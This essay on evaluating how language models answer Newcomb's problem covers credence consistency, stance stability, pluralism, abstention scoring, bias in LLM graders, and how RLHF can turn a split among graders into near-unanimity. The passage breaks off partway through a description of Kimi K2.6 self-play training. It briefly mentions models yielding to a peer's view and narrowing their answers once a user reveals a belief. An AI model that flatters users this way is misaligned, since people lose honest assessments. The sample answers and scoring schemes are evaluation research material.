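Even with a rubric, a marker's own view of Newcomb's problem can affect the marks. But markers can catch some errors whatever their view, because the model's answers conflict with each other. Suppose a model's credence is 0.3 that one-boxing is rational, and 0.4 that one-boxing is rational *and* that most philosophers will accept this by 2100. The second claim can't be true unless the first is, so it can't be more probable. One-boxers and two-boxers can both mark this as a mistake, although they disagree about what the first credence should be.

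The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) calls the general rule No Drop. If one claim entails another, a person should not be more confident in the first than in the second. For example, nobody should be more confident that George Eliot wrote more than six novels than that she wrote more than five, and we can see this without knowing how many she wrote.

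### Why inconsistent credences are less accurate

The statistician Bruno de Finetti and the philosopher James Joyce showed that credences that break the laws of probability are less accurate than they could be. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in A and also 0.6 in not-A. Its Brier loss, the squared gap between credence and truth, adds up to 0.52 over the two claims, whichever one is true. Credences of 0.5 in each would reduce the total to 0.50.

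| Credences in A and not-A | Total loss if A is true | Total loss if A is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |

The model would do better with 0.5 and 0.5 whether or not A is true. De Finetti showed that for any credences that break the laws of probability, some other credences have a lower total Brier loss in every possible case. This is never true of credences that obey the laws. The result also covers No Drop. A model with a credence of 0.3 in A and 0.5 in "A and B" would do better with 0.4 in both. Its loss would fall from 0.74 to 0.72 if A and B are both true, from 0.74 to 0.52 if only A is true, and from 0.34 to 0.32 if A is false.

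The argument depends on how we measure accuracy. If we don't square the gaps, both rows of the table add up to 1, and 0.6 and 0.6 is no worse than 0.5 and 0.5. The usual reply is that the unsquared gap is a bad measure because it rewards exaggeration. Someone who is 70% confident of rain would minimize their expected loss by reporting 100%. Joyce argued that results like de Finetti's hold for every reasonable measure.

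The argument also uses a dominance principle, which one-boxers can accept even though they reject the two-boxers' principle P1. They reject P1 because the choice of boxes is evidence about what the opaque box contains, but moving from 0.6 to 0.5 gives a model no evidence about whether A is true.

Consistency doesn't determine which credences the model should have. It could assign 0.95 to one-boxing being rational and 0.05 to its not being rational, or the reverse, and no alternative would be better than either pair in every case. The evaluator has to word the negation as "one-boxing is not rational" rather than "two-boxing is rational", because it could be that neither is rational.

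### ACCoRD

ACCoRD is the part of the Conceptual Reasoning Index that tests consistency. Cooper and colleagues had models generate almost 14,000 consistency constraints of 18 types and ran automated checks on them. They then checked and approved 567 by hand, and only those count toward the index. For each constraint, the model being tested gives probabilities or preference orderings. For instance, one copy might give its credence in A, and another its credence in "A and B".

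In August 2026 even the best models scored well below perfect on consistency, and Cooper and colleagues were very uncertain when models would get close. Yet the best score on DTBench's capability questions was already nearly perfect, so a model can know what each decision theory recommends and still have inconsistent credences.

Oesterheld's *A preliminary experiment regarding consistency as a measure* gives an example of a consistency constraint using Newcomb's problem. If evidential decision theory (EDT) implies one-boxing, a model should be at least as confident that one should one-box as it is that EDT is correct. A model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to EDT and 0.3 to one-boxing violates this constraint.

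The word "if" matters, because Ellery Eells and his followers think EDT recommends taking both boxes. One of them could consistently give EDT 0.9 and one-boxing 0.1. To be fair to them, the evaluator can ask a third question and use a weaker constraint:

credence in one-boxing ≥ credence that EDT is correct + credence that EDT recommends one box − 1

Suppose a model gives 0.6 to EDT being correct and 0.9 to EDT recommending one box. The chance that at least one of these claims is false is at most 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. So the probability that both are true is at least 0.5, and the model's credence in one-boxing must be at least 0.5. Eells's follower gives 0.9 to EDT being correct but only 0.1 to it recommending one box, which makes the minimum 0, so any credence in one-boxing passes.

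A constraint on preferences could add a third option to Newcomb's problem, $500,000 in cash. The evaluator asks separate copies of a model to compare two options at a time, and might get these answers:

- One box is better than the cash, because it almost certainly brings a million.
- The cash is better than both boxes, because people who take both usually get $1,000.
- Both boxes are better than one box, because they pay $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds.

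Each answer sounds sensible, but together they form a cycle. Someone with these preferences would pay a dollar to swap one box for both, another to swap both for the cash, and a third to swap the cash for one box. They would end up where they started, $3 poorer. EDT and CDT each avoid the cycle. EDT ranks one box first and both boxes last, while CDT always ranks both boxes above one box and ranks the cash according to the agent's credence that the opaque box is full. The model has used EDT for two comparisons and CDT for the other. *Incoherent Values?* looks for cycles like this in models' preferences and concludes that they are still some way from being fully coherent.

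### Earlier checks on forecasts

Researchers developed many of these methods for forecasting, where the answers are not yet known. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether models' forecasts followed ten rules of probability. They counted a violation only if it was at least as bad as giving an event and its negation probabilities that add up to 110%. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed the negation rule on 58% of the pairs built from questions on prediction websites.

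Paleka and colleagues also checked, once the events had happened, whether consistent models had been more accurate. The table shows six of the ten rules, with results for questions drawn from news articles. The last column shows the result of applying each rule to a forecaster who answers 50% to everything.

| Rule | Correlation between inconsistency and inaccuracy | Does 50% for everything pass? |
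|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | −0.36 | Yes |
| A paraphrase of A gets the same probability | 0.13 | Yes |
| If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.21 | Yes |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.02 | Yes |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.63 | No |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.71 | No |

The lazy forecaster passes seven of the ten rules. The three it fails, including a longer version of the last rule in the table, correlated best with accuracy on these questions. That suggests an evaluator should prefer rules that a constant answer can't satisfy. But the pattern was weaker on questions from prediction websites, and Paleka and colleagues tested few models. Some of the correlation also reflects that better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

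Adjusting GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to fit one consistency rule at a time made them more consistent with that rule, but didn't reliably make them more accurate or more consistent with other rules.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) combines all the rules into one measure. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. If a model has a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A, a trader can sell it a bet on each for 60 cents that pays $1 if it wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out $1, for a guaranteed profit of 20 cents on $2 of stakes, or 0.1 per dollar. The smallest equal change to both credences that would make them consistent is also 0.1.

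Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for 14 related probabilities about a stock's return on the next trading day. The average guaranteed profit from betting against a model ranged from 0.002 per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' accuracy varied much less, with Brier losses from 0.197 to 0.216, though the more consistent models also tended to be more accurate. Measuring consistency doesn't require knowing the outcomes, so Andrews and Sarkar could also test predictions of returns up to ten years ahead, and an evaluator can use the same measure on Newcomb's problem.

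The way an evaluator asks the questions greatly affects how consistent the answers are. For GPT-OSS-120B, adding a remark such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" made the forecasts less consistent, while asking for all 14 probabilities at once removed almost all the inconsistency. Little of the inconsistency was due to chance, since 95% of the model's answers were the same on all five attempts. The model can apparently give consistent answers when related questions appear together. An evaluator who wants to know whether users will get consistent answers should therefore ask each question in a separate conversation, as users would.

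Larger models aren't always more consistent. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) reports that smaller models were more likely to give a broad claim a higher probability than a specific claim that implies it. It warns against concluding that the larger models reason worse overall. *LogiConBench* notes that leading models score above 95% on older benchmarks of logical consistency, so evaluators need items harder than simple negations.

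### Keeping the same stance when the question changes

A model's credences can obey every law of probability while its stance depends on who is asking. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) first tests whether a model gives the same probability to one event under different descriptions, then separately tests whether its probabilities for different events fit together. Suppose a model gives one-boxing a probability of 0.9 and its negation 0.1 when a question describes the predictor as a computer, but 0.2 and 0.8 when it describes the predictor as a psychologist. Each pair adds up to 1, but the model has no settled view. Another model might recommend one box however the question is worded and still give one-boxing 0.9 and its negation 0.3, which add up to 1.2.

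In *VAL-Bench*, Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025) test whether models take a stable stance on public controversies. They used a language model to turn sections of Wikipedia about controversies into 114,745 pairs of prompts. For example, one prompt asks the model to explain why it believes that sweatshops are bad for workers, and the other asks why it believes they are a necessary and even beneficial part of development. A model with a stable view should push back against at least one prompt.

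A second language model rates each pair of responses from −2 (complete disagreement) to 2 (complete agreement). If the tested model refuses both prompts, the pair gets 2, and if it refuses only one, the pair gets 0. Gupta and colleagues then convert the average to a scale from 0 to 100. The 28 model versions they tested scored between 7 and 69.

| Model | Consistency score | Refused both prompts | Refused one prompt |
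|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 68.8 | 15% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3 | 2% | 9% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 57.4 | 0.3% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 26.4 | 0.03% | 1% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, before training as an assistant | 7.4 | 0% | 0.3% |

Gupta and colleagues attribute much of the variation to refusals, but refusals don't explain why the Claude models scored so much higher than GPT-5. If we leave out every pair with a refusal, Haiku 3.5 averages about 71 and Sonnet 4 about 69. But Sonnet 4 replied that it had too little information in 24% of its responses, and the judge could count two such replies as agreement. The judge also seems to underrate consistent models. On pairs of responses written to agree, human annotators' scores averaged 99 and the judge's averaged 82.

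A low consistency score may not mean that a model's values are unstable. "Explain why you believe that..." can be read as an instruction to write one side of a debate, and a good debating coach can write both sides without changing her mind. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) recommends testing consistency within a fixed role, since answers given in different roles may not need to agree. An evaluator could therefore also ask, "What do you yourself think about this?" after each essay. If the replies to this question match, the model was only writing what the prompt asked for, but if they differ, the prompt has changed the stance the model reports.

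The same test works for Newcomb's problem. One prompt would ask the model why it believes in taking one box, and the other why it believes in taking both. A model can pass by holding either view in both answers, or by staying neutral in both.

### Fanatics, fence-sitters and changes of mind

Consistent beliefs can still be fanatical. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. No Dutch book works against this forecaster, because the credences are all 1 or 0 and logically consistent. Likewise, a model could be certain that evidential decision theory is correct and that everyone who doubts it is irrational. Andrews says that a model can satisfy all the usual axioms and still have "terrible" beliefs and goals. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) adds that consistent preferences may still differ from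 those of the people a model is meant to represent.

A model that hedges by answering 0.5 to every question about Newcomb's problem passes most simple checks. The evaluator can catch this by asking for its credences in EDT, CDT, functional decision theory and "none of these". Exactly one of these options must be correct, so the credences should add up to 1, but four answers of 0.5 add up to 2. Oesterheld met a similar problem when he checked whether models gave the same rating to a philosophical argument and a reworded copy of it. A model that rated everything alike would look perfectly consistent, so he divided each model's inconsistency by how much its ratings varied overall. He notes that a model could exploit this measure too, by giving many 0s and 1s.

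His experiment also shows that consistency may reveal little about philosophical skill. He used 398 reworded critiques from LMCA, the benchmark of rated arguments. Across 32 models, inconsistency correlated with errors in judging arguments at 0.38, after he removed one extreme case. When he varied the instructions to a single model, GPT-5 Nano, the correlation was 0.24. Differences in consistency therefore account for about 14% of the variation in errors in the first case and about 6% in the second. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small and fairly weak model, was among the most consistent. *Position* (2026) proposes training models directly for consistency, but these results are only weak evidence that doing so would make them better at philosophy.

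A reasonable change of mind can look like inconsistency. If a model's credence in one-boxing falls from 0.6 to 0.4 during a conversation after someone explains the dominance argument, the explanation may have given it a good reason to change. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues examine whether a model's beliefs stay consistent as the conversation gets longer, which is a better standard than whether they stay the same.

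An evaluator can apply this standard by asking the model in advance how it would respond to new evidence. Suppose its credence in one-boxing is 0.6, and it thinks a peer is equally likely to agree or disagree. It says it would move to 0.7 if the peer agreed and to 0.5 if the peer disagreed. These plans fit its current credence, since 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6. If it then hears that the peer disagrees and moves to 0.5, the change isn't a fault. If it drops to 0.2, the evaluator should ask why. The model may have thought of a new argument, which its plans couldn't have included, or it may just be giving in to the peer.

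The choice of consistency rules can also be disputed. Andrews points out that standard expected utility theory rules out ambiguity aversion, a preference for known risks over unknown ones that some people consider reasonable. An evaluator who marks ambiguity aversion as an error is therefore grading against a disputed answer. No Drop is much safer, because hardly anyone on either side of Newcomb's problem would reject it.

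### Follow-up questions for answers A to D

Answers A to D each state only one credence, and any single credence between 0 and 1 is consistent on its own, so the evaluator has to ask about related claims too. For example, P1 implies that one-boxing is irrational in Newcomb's problem, so a model's credences in P1 and in the claim that one-boxing is rational are inconsistent if they add up to more than 1. The question about Newcomb's problem and two others give the following limits.

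| Follow-up question: how confident are you that... | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one-boxing is *not* the rational choice? | Exactly 0.05 | Exactly 0.95 | Exactly 0.5 | Exactly 0.4 |
| P1 is true? | At most 0.05 | At most 0.95 | At most 0.5 | At most 0.4 |
| EDT is correct and recommends one box here? | At most 0.95 | At most 0.05 | At most 0.5 | At most 0.6 |

The question about P1 is a demanding test for A because P1 sounds so plausible. If the model behind A gives P1 a probability of 0.7 in a separate conversation, that answer conflicts with its confidence in one-boxing, which commits it to rejecting P1. B is consistent with either accepting or doubting P1, but a two-boxer who doubts it, as Spencer and Wells do, needs another reason for taking both boxes.

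The evaluator can also check whether A and B apply their reasons in other cases. A's reason for taking one box is that one-boxers get rich. In Wells's variant, blue-eyed people who take one box also get rich, but only because the observer rewards blue eyes. If A's answer is that they should take both boxes, it needs a reason why getting rich counts in the original problem but not in the variant. B's reason for taking both boxes is that doing so pays more whatever the opaque box holds. By the same reasoning, a driver should refuse to pay an extortionist who threatens to break her windshield. If B's answer is that she should pay, it needs to limit its rule to things the agent can't influence.

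The evaluator needs to ask C the question about the four theories, which would show whether its 0.5 is a considered view or the answer it gives to every question. D has already named P1 as the premise that divides the two sides, so the evaluator can ask how D's credence in one-boxing would change if it became certain that P1 was true. The only consistent answer is that the credence would fall to 0.

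## Whether a good answer takes a side

People can agree that answer C is consistent and still disagree about whether it is good, because it doesn't choose a box. They might consider that suitably modest or a failure to answer the question. Answers to a contested question take roughly four forms, and the sample answers include most of them.

| Form | What the reader gets | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|
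| Verdict | One view, with or without a reason | A and B |
| Refusal to judge | No view, and no account of the views people hold | C |
| Survey | The main views and the reasons for them | D without its last sentence |
| Reasoned leaning | A survey, then a view, a reason for it and a credence | D, if it gave a reason for its leaning |

Someone who declines to judge may have a credence of 0.5 because they find both sides equally convincing, or they may have a firm opinion and keep it private. C's text fits either case, and only its stated credence suggests that C is undecided.

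### Three kinds of pluralism

In AI research, pluralism is the aim of building systems that serve people with different values and opinions. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can do this.

| Kind | What the model does | On Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Presents every reasonable view | Explains the cases for one box and for two |
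| Steerable pluralism | Adopts a particular view on request | Recommends two boxes when asked to reason by CDT |
| Distributional pluralism | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | Says "one box" 44% of the time, to match the philosophers who took a side |

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a significant share of the population would agree with it. One-boxing and two-boxing both qualify. But a view may pass only the first test if it has a good argument and hardly any supporters.

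An evaluator can score an answer for Overton pluralism with two measures from *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026). Coverage is the share of the reasonable views that the answer includes, and validity is the share of the answer's views that are reasonable. If one-boxing and two-boxing are the only reasonable views, D scores 1 on both measures. A and B each have a validity of 1 but a coverage of 0.5. C has a coverage of 0, and its validity is undefined because it presents no views.

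Coverage alone would reward padding. If D also suggested two more options, tossing a coin or walking away from both boxes, its coverage would still be 1, but its validity would fall to 0.5. The scores also depend on who decides which views are reasonable. If the evaluator added "neither choice is rational" to the list, D's coverage would drop to two-thirds.

Scoring steerable pluralism is much like theory-relative scoring, except that the model has to argue from within a theory instead of reporting what the theory implies. Philosophy Bench, a set of 100 ethical dilemmas by Benedict Brady, includes a test of this kind. According to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its behavior more than any other model tested when told to favor duties or outcomes. Across all the models, telling them to favor duties had a stronger effect than telling them to favor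 outcomes. Evaluators should therefore report separately how well a model adopts each view, because an average could hide the difference.

An evaluation can score distributional pluralism by measuring how far the model's answers are from a poll's results, but a model can score perfectly without giving any balanced answers. If it gave A to 44% of users and B to the other 56%, it would match the split among philosophers exactly, but no user would learn that there was a dispute. A model that always gave D would present both sides to every user but would score badly, because D recommends one box.

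### How many views do models cover?

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured coverage by asking people whether they felt represented. They recruited 1,208 Americans, who each answered three of 60 questions on politics, values and personal life. For each question, participants:

1. wrote down their own view
2. rated eight models' responses from 1 to 5 for how well each represented that view
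3. voted on whether they agreed with other participants' statements.

The researchers used the votes to sort participants into groups with similar opinions. A response covered a group's view if the group rated the response at least 4 on average. For example, participants held six distinct views on gun control. A response that covered only the view that gun laws should be stricter (held by 61%) and one mixed position (5%) would have a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33. If each view is weighted by its share of supporters, the figure rises to 0.66.

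| | Every view counts equally | Views weighted by number of supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Covering only one view per question | 0.17 | 0.52 (the most popular view) |
| Counting a view if any of the eight models covers it | 0.69 | 0.77 |

On the weighted measure, the average model did slightly worse than a response that satisfied only the largest group on each question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest this may be partly because ratings are noisier in large groups, whose members don't always agree about whether a response represents them.

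A less demanding test gives much higher scores. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave models medical cases in which ethical values conflict, and checked whether their explanations mentioned the values on each side before recommending a treatment. Average coverage was 0.86. The models often wrote more about the values that supported their recommendation, and their recommendations were highly consistent. So a model can cover both sides and still take a position, as D does.

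D might score differently on the two tests. It mentions both views, so it would do well if the evaluator counted mentions. But a two-boxer may not feel "mostly represented" by an answer that explains CDT fairly and then recommends one box. An evaluator who uses people's ratings may therefore be marking D down for taking a side, even if it covers all the views.

Coverage is also different from political neutrality. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with an earlier study of how politically slanted people found the same models. Models with better coverage tended to seem more slanted. The correlation between coverage and neutrality was −0.41, but with only seven models, that could easily be due to chance. The two could still differ, since a bland centrist response may avoid offending people while representing hardly anyone's views.

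Models may also cover fewer opinions once the user reveals a belief. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) found this in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, which compared models' answers with the range of opinions in about 1,200 Reddit threads. An evaluator should therefore ask about Newcomb's problem three times, once neutrally, once as a one-boxer and once as a two-boxer.

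### Giving marks for not answering

Refusing to answer can be sensible even when a question has a known answer. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 10% sure should still guess, because it has nothing to lose. To discourage guessing, the evaluator can subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model that gives its answer a credence of *p* then expects this score from answering:

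*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

The result is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. Since "I don't know" scores 0, the model should answer when its credence is above the threshold and abstain when it is below.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
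| 0.9 | 9 | −3 | 0.5 |

This works well for algebra, but on Newcomb's problem the evaluator has no neutral way to decide which answer to penalize. With a threshold of 0.75 and the key "one-box", A gets 1 point and B gets −3. With the key "two-box", they swap scores. Under an ordinary key, the key writer's opinion puts one of them one point ahead, and the penalty widens that lead to four.

If the evaluator marks neither verdict wrong, the penalty never applies, and abstaining has no advantage over answering. The evaluator could instead award points for abstaining on contested questions, but then a model could earn them by giving C's answer to every question. The penalty is still useful for claims that one-boxers and two-boxers can both check, such as what CDT recommends or how many philosophers prefer two boxes.

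### Models that take sides when they judge

Many benchmarks use a language model to grade answers, so it matters whether the grader stays neutral. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* on about 900 questions with two defensible answers, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same questions in different roles.

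| Role | Task | Neutral result |
|---|---|---|
| Answerer | Agree, disagree or call the question debatable | "Debatable" or similar |
| Pairwise judge | Compare two short texts that defend opposite answers | A tie |
| Pointwise judge | Score each text separately from 0 to 10 | Equal scores |
| Debate judge | Pick a winner after two copies of a model debate for three rounds | A tie |

The models were generally most neutral when answering questions. All of them were much less neutral as pairwise judges. Debate judges also usually took sides, especially on controversial questions and matters of taste. Pointwise judges were less neutral on those topics but more neutral on ambiguous language.

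Even the balanced answers depended on the prompt. When Radharapu and colleagues didn't offer GPT-4o a neutral option, it often chose a side. Evaluators therefore shouldn't include "debatable" among the options if they want to know whether a model will describe Newcomb's problem as contested on its own.

A judge that rarely declares a tie may still treat the question as open and simply rate one text as better argued. The transcripts suggest that the judges' verdicts depended more on reasoning and presentation than on the side taken. In debates, the share of ties depended mostly on which model was judging, not on which models were debating. This is only weak evidence for Radharapu and colleagues' conclusion that judges keep to their own initial stance, because a judge could declare few ties and still favor different sides in different debates.

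An evaluator can test a grader with two versions of D, one that recommends taking one box and one that recommends taking both. Each version gives the best reason for its choice and answers the main objection. If independent human raters from both camps find the arguments equally good but the grader consistently gives the one-boxing version a higher mark, the grader probably favors one-boxing. Such a bias is a real possibility, since all seven models in the informal test of early 2026 chose one box.

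Using several graders helps only if they have different biases. Philosophy Bench takes a majority vote of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which can correct one model's occasional mistakes but not a bias that all three share.

Graders can also misjudge coverage. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict participants' ratings on the 15 political questions and report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results, but they replaced the human ratings for only one model at a time. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores lowers the correlation with the human ranking to about 0.26 and moves Claude 3.7 Sonnet from seventh place to first. The human scores were close together, so small errors can change the order a lot, but a developer who used the predictions to choose a model could easily choose badly.

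Asking a grader narrow questions, such as "Does the answer correctly state what CDT recommends?", probably leaves less room for bias than asking which answer is better.

### The case for reticence

The main argument for keeping a model neutral is that it advises so many people. Suppose 1,000 teachers each convince ten students about Newcomb's problem, and each teacher has a 50% chance of being wrong. About 5,000 students will end up with the wrong view. If one model convinces all 10,000 students with the same chance of being wrong, the expected number is still 5,000, but either all the students are wrong or none are. If they are all wrong, nobody among them is left to argue for the right view.

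Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, similarly argues that a model that nudges people toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that the company doesn't want to settle moral questions for society.

This objection is strong against bare verdicts like A and B. It is weaker against D, which identifies the premise that divides the two sides and so makes its advice easier to disagree with. Refusing to judge also influences people on a large scale. If 10,000 students only ever get C, many may conclude that the choice is a matter of taste, which most one-boxers and two-boxers would deny.

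### The case against constant neutrality

Some users want a model that will argue with them. Ye, Moore and colleagues interviewed 21 professional philosophers at 14 American universities for *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024). None was convinced that the models of the time could reliably help with serious critical thinking. One called them "bland" and another "cowardly". Several complained that the models tried to see every side and presented all of them in an uninteresting way.

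These interviews are early evidence from a small group with unusual needs. A student, for example, may need an introduction to the subject rather than the opponent a philosopher may want. The models have also changed a lot since then. Taking sides wouldn't have resolved all the complaints, because some of the philosophers found it easy to talk models into contradicting themselves. Ye and colleagues also saw a use for a neutral tool, and one of the three roles they propose is a "Monitor" that has no view of its own but points out approaches a philosopher has overlooked.

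A more general objection is that neutrality can mislead people when one view has much better support. Sorensen and colleagues recognize this danger, known as false balance, and suggest stating how much support each view has. An answer that surveys the views on Newcomb's problem could include poll results for decision theorists and for philosophers as a whole.

An evaluator can test for false balance by mixing contested questions with similar ones that have an agreed answer, such as the $1,001 version of Newcomb's problem, where evidential and causal decision theory agree. A model that responds to this version with "philosophers disagree about this" has probably recognized the story without working out the answer. A good model would take a side on the $1,001 version and describe the dispute in the original problem.

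Models can also make the opposite mistake of missing a dispute. *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?* tested four models on 1,139 disputed factual claims, and none reliably acknowledged that the claims were disputed. Letting the models reason first made the results worse overall.

The evaluator still has to decide which questions are open. Radharapu and colleagues include the question of whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures. They accept that people may disagree about whether such a question belongs in the set, and that a neutral answer isn't always best even when people disagree.

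### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its guidelines for model behavior, sets a default close to a survey of views by calling for an objective point of view. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes the central idea as "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance". Under these guidelines, models should generally not take a stance on moral questions, but they also shouldn't treat all views as equally valid. For example, they should say plainly that slavery is wrong.

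Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information on contested questions and not to volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. If a user asks for its opinion, Claude may decline to share it while acknowledging that it has one. This reticence applies mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic rules out false balance and considers it dishonest to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy.

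Poole-Dayan and colleagues quote Meta's aim of making Llama 4 a model that can explain both sides of a contentious issue and "doesn't favor some views over others". Meta reported that Llama 4 showed a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3. But in the coverage study, Llama 3.3 represented more of people's views, so reducing bias doesn't automatically improve coverage.

C fits none of these guidelines well because it doesn't explain what each side thinks. A and B leave out the opposing view. D's survey fits all three, but its closing advice is harder to classify. Newcomb's problem is contested but isn't a hot-button issue, and a user who asks which box to take has arguably asked for a recommendation. A model following OpenAI's default might still reasonably leave out that advice.

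If an evaluator asks only "What should the agent do?", a neutral answer may mean that the model can't weigh the arguments, or that its developer trained it to withhold its views. It is better to ask for a survey of the main positions, then follow up by asking for the model's own leaning, credence and reasons. The evaluator can mark the survey for coverage and validity, and the leaning for the quality of its argument. If the model declines the follow-up, the evaluator should record a refusal instead of a wrong answer.

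## What training on a contested answer key does to a model

A benchmark that takes a side on Newcomb's problem does limited harm if developers only use it to compare models, but it can do more harm if they train on it. If a developer rewards a model for answering "one box", the model will one-box more often. It may also change its answers to questions the developer never asked, such as which decision theory is correct. And its one-boxing will be weaker evidence that one-boxing is right, because the training would have produced that answer whether or not it was correct.

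An evaluator should test for each of these effects separately, since a model could learn to one-box on a single puzzle without changing its answers to other questions.

### How a 60–40 split becomes near unanimity

Developers often have no written answer key. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They then fit a reward model, a second model that scores answers, and train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

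The usual reward model assumes that if two answers have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the share of people who prefer the first is

exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂)).

If 60% of graders prefer the one-boxing answer, its score must be higher than the two-boxing answer's by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, the logarithm of the odds. At this stage, the gap still represents the 60–40 split exactly.

The split disappears when the language model maximizes its score. With nothing to hold it back, it would one-box every time, since that always scores higher. As Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out, it would do the same if only 51% of graders preferred that answer. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model's original behavior. If the penalty has weight β, the best possible result for the model is

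final odds = starting odds × exp(score gap / β).

If the model starts out equally likely to one-box or two-box, a weight of 1 gives odds of exp(0.405) = 1.5, so it one-boxes 60% of the time. A weight of 0.1 gives odds of exp(4.05), or about 58 to 1, so it one-boxes 98% of the time.

| Penalty weight β | 60% of graders prefer one-boxing | 51% prefer it | 44% prefer it, like philosophers in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
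| 1 | 60% | 51% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 52% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 60% | 8% |
| 0.01 | Almost 100% | 98% | Almost 0% |

Developers often use even smaller weights. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) calculate that with a common weight of 0.001, a score gap of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. They stress that perfectly successful training would produce this result, so better training wouldn't fix it. Real runs usually stop before they get that far, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

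A weight of 1 preserves the graders' split only if the model starts out evenly divided, so it isn't a general solution either. If the model one-boxes 90% of the time, its odds of one-boxing rise from 9 to 13.5, and it ends up at 93%, although only 60% of graders favor that answer. If it starts at 10%, it ends up at 14%. Xiao and colleagues found that the models they tested usually began with a strong preference for one of two answers. They use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the minority view practically vanishes.

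They blame the penalty, because it carries the model's original bias into the result. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead blames the goal of maximizing expected reward. Both explanations are partly right. The model's starting odds enter the formula through the penalty, but when β is small, a slight difference in scores can outweigh them.

The 98% is how often the model recommends one box, not how confident it is. But a user who asks once will almost certainly get that recommendation, with no sign that four in ten graders preferred the other answer. The problem gets worse if the developer uses this model instead of people to compare answers for its successor. If its preferences as a grader match its own answers, the score gap becomes 4.05, and the same training produces odds of more than 10¹⁷ to 1.

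### Training Kimi K2.6 against copies of itself

Training can push a model toward one side of Newcomb's problem even if no grader expresses a view about it. In August 2026, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reported an experiment on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The experimenters trained it on 32 short games against another copy of itself. In one game, two vendors sell the same goods at a fair, and each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to keep the standard price or cut it.

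| | Other copy holds | Other copy slashes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold (cooperate) | +1 | −1 |
| Slash (defect) | +2 | 0 |

This is the twin prisoner's dilemma. The games never mentioned prisoners, Newcomb or decision theory, though Kimi reliably recognized the structure anyway.

Kimi made 16 separate attempts at each game, and each attempt's grade was its average payoff against the other 15. Training made attempts that beat the group's average more likely in future and attempts that fell short less likely. If 10 of the 16 cooperate, the grades are:

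- Each cooperator faces 9 cooperators and 6 defectors, and scores (9 × 1 − 6 × 1)/15 = 0.2.
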